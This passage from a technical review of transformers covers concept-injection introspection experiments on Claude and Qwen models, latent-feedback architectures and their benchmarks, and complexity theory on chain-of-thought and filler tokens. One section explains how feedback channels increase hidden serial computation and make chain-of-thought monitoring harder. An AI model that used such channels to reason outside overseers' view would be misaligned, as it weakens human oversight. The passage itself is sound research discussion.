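The wiring shows that a model could use its earlier hidden states, but not that it does. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models by altering their hidden states. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words. Adding this vector to the hidden states at some layer, which is called concept injection, makes the model represent bread at positions where the text doesn't mention it.

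In the test most relevant to memory, the model reads a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and has to name the word that comes to mind. The experimenter writes the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asks in the next message whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models typically answer that it was an accident.

Lindsey then ran the same conversation with the vector for the forced word added at the positions of the sentence, before the reply. In the successful cases, the model now answered that it had meant to say the word and made up a reason why it had come to mind. The text was identical in both versions and only the hidden states at earlier positions differed, so attention must have carried the difference forward.

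Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and forced words, and another model judged whether each answer disowned the word. Disavowals fell significantly when Lindsey injected the forced word's vector before the reply, but only within a certain range of layers, with the largest effect slightly over halfway up Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. One control used the vector for a different random word, in case any disturbance would change the answer. Another added the matching vector only at the later question, after the forced word, and produced no similar effect.

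Lindsey's explanation is that the model checks the word in its reply against what it had predicted at earlier positions. An attention head could do this if its query represented the word that appeared and its key represented the word predicted at the earlier position. Alternatively, the injection may have made the model treat the sentence as related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response whatever the model had predicted. To guard against this, Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but a model might do that and still treat the sentence as being about bread. Under either explanation, the words alone cannot account for the later answer, which also depended on earlier hidden states.

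In another experiment, Lindsey injected nothing and instead told a model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As the model wrote, its hidden states moved toward the vector for that word, and they did so more than when it was told not to think about the word. In Opus 4.1, this trace had faded to its usual level by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the words the model wrote. The experiment is evidence that models carry hidden content along, but it doesn't show that they work on that content, because "aquariums" appeared in the prompt and attention could have copied it from there.

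### Injecting a concept into the cache alone

Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that each experiment used only one or a few prompt templates and that models never encounter injections in training.

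This experiment is weaker evidence about memory than the forced-word test, because the injection continued while the model was answering and could have acted on the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, is open-weight and has 64 layers. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply, which put the altered keys and values into the cache. Then they removed the vector, asked the model about an injection, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of letting it write an answer. The model had no unusual text of its own to draw on and the vector was gone, so any evidence of the injection had to come from the cache.

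With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the opening message also included a document that summarized janus's argument about information flow and contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this wording of the question.

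Some information about which concept had been injected also survived. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, in shuffled order, and applied its output step to a hidden state near the top of the stack to see which number ranked highest. This identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". With the best of 24 prompts, the choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the injected concept, while the text carried none because it did not depend on the concept.

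The signal appeared where the rule of access implies it should. The injection ended at layer 42, but the tendency to answer "yes" emerged only at about layer 48. It peaked at close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore have information about its earlier states that its answers mostly leave out.

The results depend heavily on the prompt, and nobody has explained why. When the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the meaningless filler gave the highest accuracy, 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the document about information flow reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. So the document's success with the smaller model is not evidence that the model understood and followed the explanation.

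### Introspection or detection of anomalies

Several follow-ups dispute whether a "yes" shows that the model detected an injection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections into Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to say yes to any question, which fully explained its apparent success at yes-or-no detection. But they found partial introspection on tasks that a general shift toward "yes" couldn't solve. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for the same shift and found that the model's chance of saying yes changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by as much as 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, the change on these harder questions was larger than on the questions about injection.

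When their hidden states are altered, large open models can often detect that something has happened without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report that such models tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that altered the prompt instead of the hidden states, and three open-weight models could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of change. They argue that a model could pass the original test by detecting any irregularity, without monitoring its own states in particular. They would count as introspection only a separate process that takes the model's own computation as its subject, and they think behavior alone cannot establish that such a process exists.

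Two studies have looked inside the models for the mechanism. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to features in the layers just after the injection, which respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce a "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that when Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the hidden-state directions associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a small circuit of attention heads that recurs across three model families. It also defends the broader use of the word "introspection", which includes detecting a change inside the model if the report depends on that change through an internal route and isn't just a direct translation of it into words.

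This dispute matters much less for the question of information flow. Singh and colleagues' result fits the architecture well. Later layers read an odd word in the prompt as hidden states, just as they read an injection, so a model has no obvious reason to treat the two differently. An anomaly detector that responds to an injection made several positions earlier still needs attention to carry the evidence. Hahami and colleagues' finding is a stronger reason for caution, because a general push toward "yes" can look like a memory of something specific. The choice among nine concepts is better evidence here, because such a push would not help a model pick the right number from a shuffled list.

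### What the view concedes about long chains

None of this lengthens a model's chain of hidden computation, so Korbak and colleagues' argument about long serial work still holds. The experiments don't challenge it either, because they put a single concept into the hidden states and tested whether later layers could use it, which takes only a few steps.

A model's working memory may include more than the text it writes. A model could compare many options in parallel at many positions, keep the results in its cache, and write down only a word that depends on them. The next step may therefore start from a short or uninformative token but get most of its information through attention.

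The later the layer that produced a stored result, the less the model can still do with it. In Llama 3.1 405B, 116 layers can build on a result from layer 10 at an earlier position, but only 26 can build on one from layer 100. If a search requires another long round of work on a result from layer 100, the model has to write enough of that result into the text for the lower layers to start from, or compute it again.

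## The view that the narrow token channel is a fault to be repaired

Some engineers think it is wasteful for a model to have to write out or recompute results its deep layers have already produced. Latent feedback returns a deep hidden state to lower layers at the next position. Researchers published about a dozen designs for it in 2026.

Tirosh and colleagues expect several benefits. A model could reuse results from its deep layers instead of recomputing them. It could keep representing several possible continuations after sampling one of them. Its chain of computation could also lengthen with the text, as in a recurrent network, without passing through sampled tokens.

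### The Feedback Transformer

The idea goes back to 2020, when researchers at Facebook proposed the Feedback Transformer in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. At each position, the model merges the states of all its layers into one memory vector:

$$m_t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\operatorname{softmax}_\ell(w^\ell)\,x_t^{\ell}$$

Each layer $\ell$ has one learned scalar weight, $w^\ell$. Every layer at later positions attends to these memory vectors instead of to the states from the layer below, so even the first layer can use the top layer's output from earlier positions.

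The researchers tested it on programs of 100 random statements. Each statement sets a variable, raises or lowers it by one, changes it only if another variable has a certain value, or prints it. Each update puts a variable's value one layer higher, so an ordinary transformer runs out of layers.

| Model | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 47.4% | 29.1% |
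| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 82.8% | 32.1% |
| Feedback Transformer | 99.1% | 92.6% |

The LSTM can update a value repeatedly, but it has to fit all the values into one vector, and it did badly with five variables. The Feedback Transformer keeps a separate memory vector for every position. It tracked a walker through 100 random moves on a grid with 100% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary transformer.

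The design had to be trained sequentially, because each memory vector includes the top layer and the next position has to wait for it. The Facebook researchers recovered some speed by letting all layers share one set of keys and values, and considered the result not much slower than a standard transformer. But Wang and colleagues say sequential training limited the design's scalability, and the 2026 designs differ from it mainly in how they avoid the wait.

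### Fusing the top state with the next token

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues developed at Microsoft, leaves attention and the KV cache alone and changes only what enters the first layer. An ordinary model enters the embedding $e_t$ of the token it has just sampled. This one enters a combination of that embedding and the top state from the previous position:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1}^{L}\odot\sigma\!\left(W^G e_t\right)$$

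$W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. The model still needs the token because it computes the hidden state before the random draw, so the state cannot include the outcome.

Wang and colleagues did not simply add the two, though that would look more natural, because they worried that a model could then learn to ignore the hidden state and act as an ordinary transformer. They saw no sign of this in a small experiment with sums. Their method adds two matrix multiplications per token, less than 1% of the computation in a forward pass. Their model has 1,536 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of about 100,000, so the path back to the first layer can carry up to 24,576 bits, at 16 bits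 per number, instead of 17.

To train the model without processing positions one at a time, they run it over the same text several times. With four positions, the first pass runs normally and produces a top state at each one. For the second pass, they shift these states one place to the right, fuse each with the embedding at its new position, and run the whole stack again on all four positions in parallel. Position 2 now has the state it would have in real use, since position 1 has nothing before it. Position 3 does not, because the state it received from position 2 was computed before position 2 had any feedback. A third pass corrects position 3, and a fourth corrects position 4.

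An exact result for a text of 8,192 tokens would therefore take 8,192 passes. In practice, the states almost stop changing after three, and nobody has fully explained why. Wang and colleagues suggest that it helps to keep the token embeddings fixed across passes and to train the model to predict the next token well after each pass.

A model in use feeds its state back thousands of times, far more often than any affordable training run can imitate, so small errors could build up. In a test with a billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues used one pass for 75% of the training batches and two for the rest. The model did well for as many passes as it had trained on, but its predictions got worse and its states became unstable as they added more. They then gave 3% of the batches a third pass. This was enough to keep the loss, the measure of prediction error, flat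 through 30 passes, and the model remained similarly stable at 1,000. The training cost, in passes per batch, was

$$0.75\times1+0.22\times2+0.03\times3=1.28$$

times that of an ordinary run. The extra passes come late, so training can start from an ordinary checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Another measure deals with prompts. In each later pass, a stretch of random length at the start of the text keeps its plain embeddings, which accustoms the model to a prompt that it has read in a single ordinary pass.

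### Results at a billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens, then tuned them to follow instructions. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 harder math problems. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored here by whether any of three attempts succeeds. The table compares the 1.28-times run with ordinary transformers. In the last column, the model also reads the prompt a second time with feedback.

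| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.6% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 41.7% |

The columns with feedback off and on use the same weights, so the three-point gain on GSM8K comes from the channel, not the extra training. The other gains from turning feedback on are under a point, and MATH-500 falls by 0.6 points, or three problems. Before instruction tuning, MATH-500 was also the only test that feedback did not consistently improve, especially in the larger runs. With more three-pass batches, which took 1.5 times the ordinary training compute, the model reached 49.0% on MATH-500 and 73.1% on GSM8K.

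Wang and colleagues report that their models match or approach ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Training took 1.28 to 1.5 times as much compute per token, so most of this advantage disappears at equal compute. The developer still needs less text, which matters when good text is scarce, and gets a better model that takes about the same compute to run.

They also expected a model that can keep intermediate results in its hidden state to write less. Without example solutions in the prompt, the model trained on 200 billion tokens did write shorter solutions to MATH-500 when feedback was on. The effect weakened after instruction tuning or when the prompt included worked examples. Their explanation is that ordinary models wrote the examples, so learning to imitate them makes the model write everything down again.

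### States supplied by a teacher

LIFT, a design by Tirosh and colleagues, avoids the repeated passes. During training, it takes the states from a teacher, an already trained language model that reads all positions of the same text in parallel. All the states are therefore available before LIFT starts, just as the true tokens are.

Different models represent information differently in their hidden states, so LIFT builds its state from next-token probabilities. It takes the 1,024 most probable next tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. An added layer combines this average with the embedding of the actual token. During most of training, the probabilities come from a teacher model, and LIFT learns to predict them along with the next token. For the last tenth of training, and in use, LIFT runs without the teacher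 and feeds back states built from its own probabilities.

Their clearest test of what feedback adds is tracking five objects through a series of shuffles. There are 120 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. All the models have two layers and about two million parameters, and were trained on series of up to 16 shuffles.

| Model | 6 shuffles | 12 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
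|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, long training | Solved | 3% | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| LIFT taught by that transformer | Solved | 100% | About 50% | Fails | Fails |
| LIFT taught by a recurrent LIFT | Solved | Solved | Solved | 96% | 65% |

The recurrent LIFT in the last row is a copy that Tirosh and colleagues trained one position at a time, which is slower than training in parallel. It solved every length up to 16. A model trained in parallel on the recurrent copy's states learned to carry the arrangement forward, and still did so at four times its training length.

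The middle row is more surprising because the student solved series that its teacher could not. One explanation that fits the numbers is that the teacher's states give the correct arrangement after about six shuffles, and the student's two layers can handle about six more. Tirosh and colleagues stress that this student did not acquire unlimited depth. A feedback channel makes long chains possible, but whether a model learns to use it that way depends on the states it trains on.

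They also trained LIFT on ordinary text at three sizes. With a billion parameters and 107 billion training tokens, it reached a perplexity of 18.8, against 19.8 for an ordinary transformer. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The ordinary model reached 19.2 when it was trained on 152 billion tokens to offset the compute used to run LIFT's teacher. A control that learned to imitate the teacher's predictions but had no feedback channel reached 19.4. But on sums of up to ten single-digit numbers, this control did slightly better than LIFT at the largest size, so the arithmetic gain at that size may come more from the teacher than from the channel.

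### Where the state comes from and where it goes

The top layer may be a poor source for the state because it is used to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding the state from different blocks (layers, each with attention and feedforward parts) to the next input. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in another. This fits Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments with injected concepts, in which the signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

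Other designs connect layers inside the stack. In *T²MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) send the state of a middle layer back to an earlier layer at the next position. They found that looping through the middle layers often works better than looping through all of them. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) also takes the state from one chosen depth but makes it available to every block. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) extends that design with extra positions after each token, where the model continues from its hidden state before choosing the next token. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026), each layer passes a state to the same layer at the next position, as in a recurrent network.

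Recirculation, by Mozer and colleagues, adds a link from a deep layer to an earlier one in a trained model, without changing the model's weights. It rescales the deep layer's state to a size similar to that of the earlier layer's state, then replaces part of the earlier state with it. *Write Back the $\Delta$* (2026) takes up this design and examines whether it should send back the full state.

Xiong and colleagues' own design, Attention Latent Feedback, avoids choosing one source. It treats the attention and feedforward parts of each layer as separate steps, numbered from the bottom. Leaving out a rescaling factor, the input to step $l$ at position $t$ is

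$$(1-g_l)\,a_l+g_l\sum_{i\ge l}w_{l,i}\,M_i\,b_i$$

Here $a_l$ is the usual input from the steps below, and $b_i$ is the output of step $i$ at the previous position. The learned map $M_i$ adapts that output for use as feedback, the weights $w_{l,i}$ sum to one, and $g_l$ sets the share of the input that comes from feedback. The sum covers only step $l$ and the steps above it, because ordinary attention already provides access to the steps below. The model also adds the previous position's top state to the token embedding.

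| Design | Source of the state | Where it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Transformer | All layers, merged, at all earlier positions | Attention in every layer |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Top layer | Input |
| LIFT | Output probabilities | Input |
| T²MLR | One middle layer | One earlier layer |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | One chosen layer | Every layer |
| Recirculation | One deep layer | One earlier layer |
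| Attention Latent Feedback | All steps at the same depth or above | Every step, and the input |

Xiong and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models, the largest with 4.0 billion parameters, and used two passes for the last quarter of training. They report loss in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

| Model | Ordinary | Full-bandwidth | Attention Latent Feedback |
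|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6B | 2.058 | 2.045 | 2.033 |
| 2.6B | 1.940 | 1.926 | 1.917 |
| 4.0B | 1.846 | 1.832 | 1.824 |

In the largest model, average accuracy on seventeen tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, while the full-bandwidth design reached 46.3%. An ordinary 1.6B model needed 1.38 times as much text to reach the same loss. Training took 1.25 times as much compute, and generating each token took about 1.1% more. The tests require only short answers or a choice between options, so they don't show whether the design helps with long written reasoning. Each token goes through only 162 million of the model's 4.0 billion parameters, so this isn't necessarily a larger test than Wang and colleagues', which used one billion parameters.

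Most of the benefit comes from outputs at nearby depths. When each step read a plain average of four outputs, from its own depth and the three steps above, the models kept 89% to 94% of the improvement in loss. Connections from the top of the stack to the bottom contributed much less than one might expect from the argument about wasted work.

### Adding feedback to a finished model

A larger test came in November 2026. Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, added feedback to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open-weight model with 4.2 billion parameters, all of which work on every token. They gave each position a second running vector, $B$, beside the usual one, $A$. Each attention or feedforward part reads a mixture of the two and adds its output $y$ to both:

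$$u=r_A A+r_B B,\qquad A\leftarrow A+y,\qquad B\leftarrow B+s_B\,y$$

The final $B$ at one position is rescaled and becomes the starting $B$ at the next. Training starts with $r_B$ at zero everywhere, so the modified model at first behaves exactly like the original and can learn to use the new vector gradually. The design adds only 2,752 parameters.

Both this model and an ordinary copy then trained on the same 5 billion tokens. The model with feedback did better by 7 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, by 13 points on the 2025 AIME, and by 5 points on the easier AMC. Across the three competitions, it scored 75.8% and the ordinary model scored 67.9%. The feedback model's solutions were also 9% to 16% shorter. With a quarter as much fine-tuning as the ordinary model, it already scored 71.5%, although the ordinary model had used 1.4 times as much compute.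 On a broader set of tests, it led by 1.5 points when the models used equal data, but had no lead when they used equal compute.

The separate vector seems to matter. When Cai and colleagues added T²MLR's feedback to the same model in a smaller experiment, it gave less than 40% of the improvement in loss. Recycler, a ByteDance design that adds the top state to the next token's embedding, gave 20%. Cai and colleagues could not get the full-bandwidth design to beat the ordinary model, probably because they trained it far less than its developers had. A first layer trained only on token embeddings doesn't easily adapt to a different input in the same place.

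Training could set $r_B$ and $s_B$ freely in every layer, so their values show where feedback was useful. Reading and writing were both strongest around the middle of the model's 32 layers, and the top third wrote almost nothing. Feedback from the middle lets those layers work repeatedly on their own results, which ordinary attention doesn't allow, though each token extends that computation by less than the full depth of the network.

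### What the gains cost

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 60 to 778 million parameters trained with and without feedback. Both kinds used the same amount of compute, but those without feedback made more passes over the text. When there was little text for the size of the model, extra passes were a better use of compute than feedback. With a compute budget of two full passes, feedback broke even at about 33 unique tokens per parameter and saved 44% to 48% of the compute at 400. Current models train on far more text than the break-even point requires.

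These figures assume a fixed model size. In Huang and colleagues' fitted formula, feedback helps as much as adding 10% to 19% more parameters but takes 20% to 27% more training compute, so a developer who can choose the size does slightly better with a larger ordinary transformer. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that a larger ordinary model was about as good a use of the extra training compute. However, the larger model uses more compute for every token it generates, while feedback adds very little. The economic case for feedback is therefore strongest for models that will serve many users.

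Tirosh and colleagues got a less favorable result when they trained several 135-million-parameter models with equal compute. An ordinary transformer and LIFT both reached a perplexity of 18.0, while the full-bandwidth design reached 18.6 and T²MLR 19.9. The tests used different data and designs, and Tirosh and colleagues had to write the full-bandwidth code themselves because the original code was not yet public. The design's gate may also have hurt its result, since Xiong and colleagues got a lower loss by adding the top state to the embedding, as Huang and colleagues do, than by using the full-bandwidth model's gated fusion.

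Training the temporal residual takes 2.9 times the compute per token of fine-tuning. In Cai and colleagues' software, it also generates text at only 66% to 86% of the ordinary speed, a bigger slowdown than the small amount of added arithmetic would suggest. Feedback also interferes with a common way to speed up generation, in which a model proposes several tokens at once, because each new token needs the finished state of the one before.

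Stability remains a problem because training uses a few parallel passes, while generation feeds the state back at every token. Cai and colleagues compared eight training recipes. The one that trained with two passes had the lowest loss when evaluated with two passes but the highest when evaluated with eight. Choosing by the usual measure would have selected this recipe, although it was no more accurate than the ordinary model in actual use. The recipe they adopted runs six passes but updates the parameters using only the last two, which makes the loss almost independent of the number of passes.

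### Reinforcement learning on stored text

Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning. A model writes many solutions, and the training software then calculates how probable each token was and makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely. With an ordinary transformer, the software can calculate every probability from the stored text in one parallel pass. With feedback, each probability also depends on hidden states that the text doesn't contain. To recover them exactly, the software would have to go through the solution one token at a time.

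Wang and colleagues proposed two shortcuts but did not try them in training. The software could store the hidden states along with the text, or approximate them with a few parallel passes. On sample texts, the approximation came close to the true probabilities after three passes.

Cai and colleagues then tried both on the temporal residual. With three parallel passes, the model improved quickly for the first 100 steps. Its accuracy then fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps, and its solutions shrank from over 10,000 tokens to about 1,000. With stored states, training remained stable. In a separate run with their final recipe, which also used stored states, the model stayed ahead of the ordinary one, though its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 4.2. Stored states are exact only if the model hasn't changed since it wrote the solution. Faster training systems often learn from solutions that a slightly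 older version of the model wrote, and the problem is still open for those systems.

### Longer computation outside the text

Wang and colleagues point out that writing $T$ tokens with $L$ layers involves a chain of about $T\times L$ layers with or without latent feedback. In an ordinary transformer, a chain of that length has to pass through every sampled token. Their model adds a second path that carries whole vectors alongside the tokens, so the longest part of the chain that can avoid sampled tokens grows from one pass to the whole text.

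Their model has the same dimensions as the earlier 24-layer example, so feedback over 1,000 tokens raises its opaque serial depth about a thousandfold, even though the model still outputs ordinary words. Sheffield and colleagues list full-bandwidth transformers among the designs that fail their test for readable tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback makes a chain of thought harder to monitor, and suggest that future monitors read the hidden states directly.

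The depth figure describes what the architecture allows, but Wang and colleagues' model seems to use little of that depth. They took four of its solutions to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the KV cache from the text alone. Three parallel passes reproduced the keys and values with an error of about 1.2%, compared with about 1% from rounding alone, and gave the same most likely next token 99.88% of the time. Three passes can carry an unwritten result through the stack only three times, so almost nothing in these solutions depended on a longer hidden chain. Four solutions are a small sample, but one would expect this result from a model that never trained with more than three passes.

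Training can change this. Cai and colleagues replaced between 25% and 90% of each worked solution in their training data with contentless filler tokens. They then asked the model for an answer after a run of fillers, with no written reasoning. On GSM8K, the model with feedback got 21% right when it answered immediately and 40% after 1,024 fillers. Over six tests it gained 10 points on average, while an ordinary model with the same training lost about two. The gain disappeared when the researchers set the carried vector to zero at the filler positions.

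Up to 16 fillers had no effect, and most of the improvement came between 64 and 1,024. This suggests a long hidden computation, but it doesn't establish how many of the thousand steps built on one another. The experiment used one training run of a slightly larger variant of the design. Models trained on normal solutions gained nothing from fillers, even with feedback, so the ability appeared only when training required it. It was also far weaker than written reasoning, which lets even the ordinary model solve more than 90% of the GSM8K problems.

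## What written tokens and blank tokens each add in serial steps

Every extra token, even a dot, gives a transformer another position to compute in. The extra position might therefore help because of what the model writes there, or merely because it exists. If the position alone were enough, a model could do long reasoning while writing only dots.

Suppose a model has to follow a long series of the five-object shuffles and has enough layers to apply four in one pass. If it writes down the resulting arrangement using one of 120 tokens, one for each possible arrangement, the next column can start from there and apply four more. If it writes a dot instead, the arrangement stays at the top of the old column, where the next column can't read it. A thousand dots would add a thousand columns, but none would have enough layers to get past the fourth shuffle.

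### Circuits of fixed depth

Opaque serial depth gives a number for one particular model. Complexity theorists usually ask how the depth of a circuit has to grow as its input gets longer. They sort problems into classes, in each of which the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may read any number of inputs at once.
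- TC0 also allows majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count.
- NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. TC0 is proven to be larger than AC0. The standard example of a problem in TC0 but not in AC0 is parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but this is unproven.

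The usual test case is combining a series of shuffles of five objects. A circuit can combine the shuffles in pairs, so its depth only needs to grow with the logarithm of their number, which puts the problem in NC1. It is also as hard as any problem in that class, so if circuits of one fixed depth could solve it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same. Finding where a dial with 60 positions ends up after a series of turns is much easier, even though it also looks sequential. The order of the turns makes no difference, so a circuit can add them up.

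### What written tokens add

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and an attention layer can average over the whole text, much as a majority gate counts over all its inputs. A single pass provably stays within TC0 if the model's numbers have few enough bits. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit, AC0, for models whose bits per number don't increase with the length of the text. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought point to TC0. So if the conjecture is right, no transformer can solve the shuffle problem at every length by answering immediately.

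In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve changes with the number of tokens it writes before it answers.

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most L, the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
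| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the shuffles, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 symbols, a chain of $\log_2 n$ tokens is about ten tokens long. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem that a chain this short would help solve, and Li and colleagues proved that, under their fixed-bit assumption, it doesn't let a model solve problems outside AC0. To add much, the chain has to grow roughly in proportion to the input length.

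The general result, for a chain of $t(n)$ tokens, is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

A model that writes $t$ tokens can do whatever a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer with a tape for memory) can do in $t$ steps. The model cannot solve problems that need much more than $t$ cells of memory.

The proof for finite-state machines shows how writing a token lets a transformer use its layers again. A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For the shuffles, the states are the 120 arrangements. The transformer in the proof writes each state as a token, which enters the bottom layer at the next step. Attention then fetches the next symbol from the input, and a feedforward network computes the new state from the two. Every step runs through the same few layers, starting from the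 bottom.

A Turing machine's tape can hold far more information than one token, so Merrill and Sabharwal have the model write only what changes at each step: the new state, the symbols written to the tape and the direction of movement. To read the tape at the current position, attention adds up all the movements so far and retrieves the latest token that recorded a change there. Each token contains only a small, fixed amount of information, and together the tokens form a complete log of the computation.

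In these proofs, the researchers choose the weights themselves, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find such weights. The upper limits, however, apply to any model, regardless of its training.

### What blank tokens add

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives the matching result for blank tokens. Appending blanks to the input lets fixed-depth transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0, provided the number of blanks can grow as any polynomial in the input's length. TC0 is the upper limit of what these transformers can solve in a single pass, so blanks let them reach that limit but not exceed it.

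Their proof gives each blank one combination of positions to work on. For example, the task might be to decide whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero. There are a million ways to pick a first, second and third number, so the model needs a million blanks. Each blank fetches its three numbers and adds them up, all in the same layers, and a later layer checks whether any sum was zero. The blanks greatly increase the total work, but the longest chain of steps is still a lookup, a sum and a check. To lengthen that chain without written tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal had to loop the layers, with the number of loops growing as the input grows.

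London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, assign one blank to each gate of a circuit and one to each wire. One transformer layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the next computes the gates those wires lead to. Each circuit layer therefore takes two transformer layers, so a 24-layer model could run a circuit up to twelve layers deep this way, however many blanks it had.

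When each number has a fixed number of bits, London and Kanade proved that polynomially many blanks add power, at least if the designer may choose new weights for each input length. They also proved that blanks can't replace layers. For any number of layers, a model with some larger number of layers can solve additional problems, even when both models may use any polynomial number of blanks. Neither proof depends on a conjecture, because theorists already know a great deal about the limits of AC0. When the number of bits in each number grows with the length of the text, London and Kanade could not prove that blanks add power, although they expected it.

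They then trained two-layer models on parity, with strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without blanks, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. When the researchers removed the mask, so that every position could attend to the whole string, accuracy stayed near perfect up to 200 bits. It was higher still with the mask in place and one blank per bit. This fits how the mask works, since only the last position in an ordinary model can attend to the entire input, and each blank adds another position that can.

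None of the models learned parity when trained only on the final answer, so London and Kanade also trained them on intermediate results. The model with blanks was trained to predict at its $j$-th blank whether the string had at least $j$ ones. The ordinary model could not count the whole string at every position, so it was trained on the parities of successively longer prefixes, which is a more serial method. Some of the gap between the models may come from this difference in training.

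### Early tests with language models

The first tests on language models mostly found no benefit from filler tokens. According to London and Kanade, Lanham and colleagues found that a model did worse when dots replaced its chain of thought. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes similar tests at Redwood Research, in which unrelated text before the answer did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

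Models did better when they were trained to use blank tokens. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues pretrained a model with up to 50 pause tokens before its answer, and its scores rose on tests that included GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to use rows of dots on simple mathematical tasks. London and Kanade note that this worked only when the training showed the model how to split the task into parallel parts. Ordinary written reasoning doesn't show this split, because people mostly write one step after another.

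### Counting to 300 before answering

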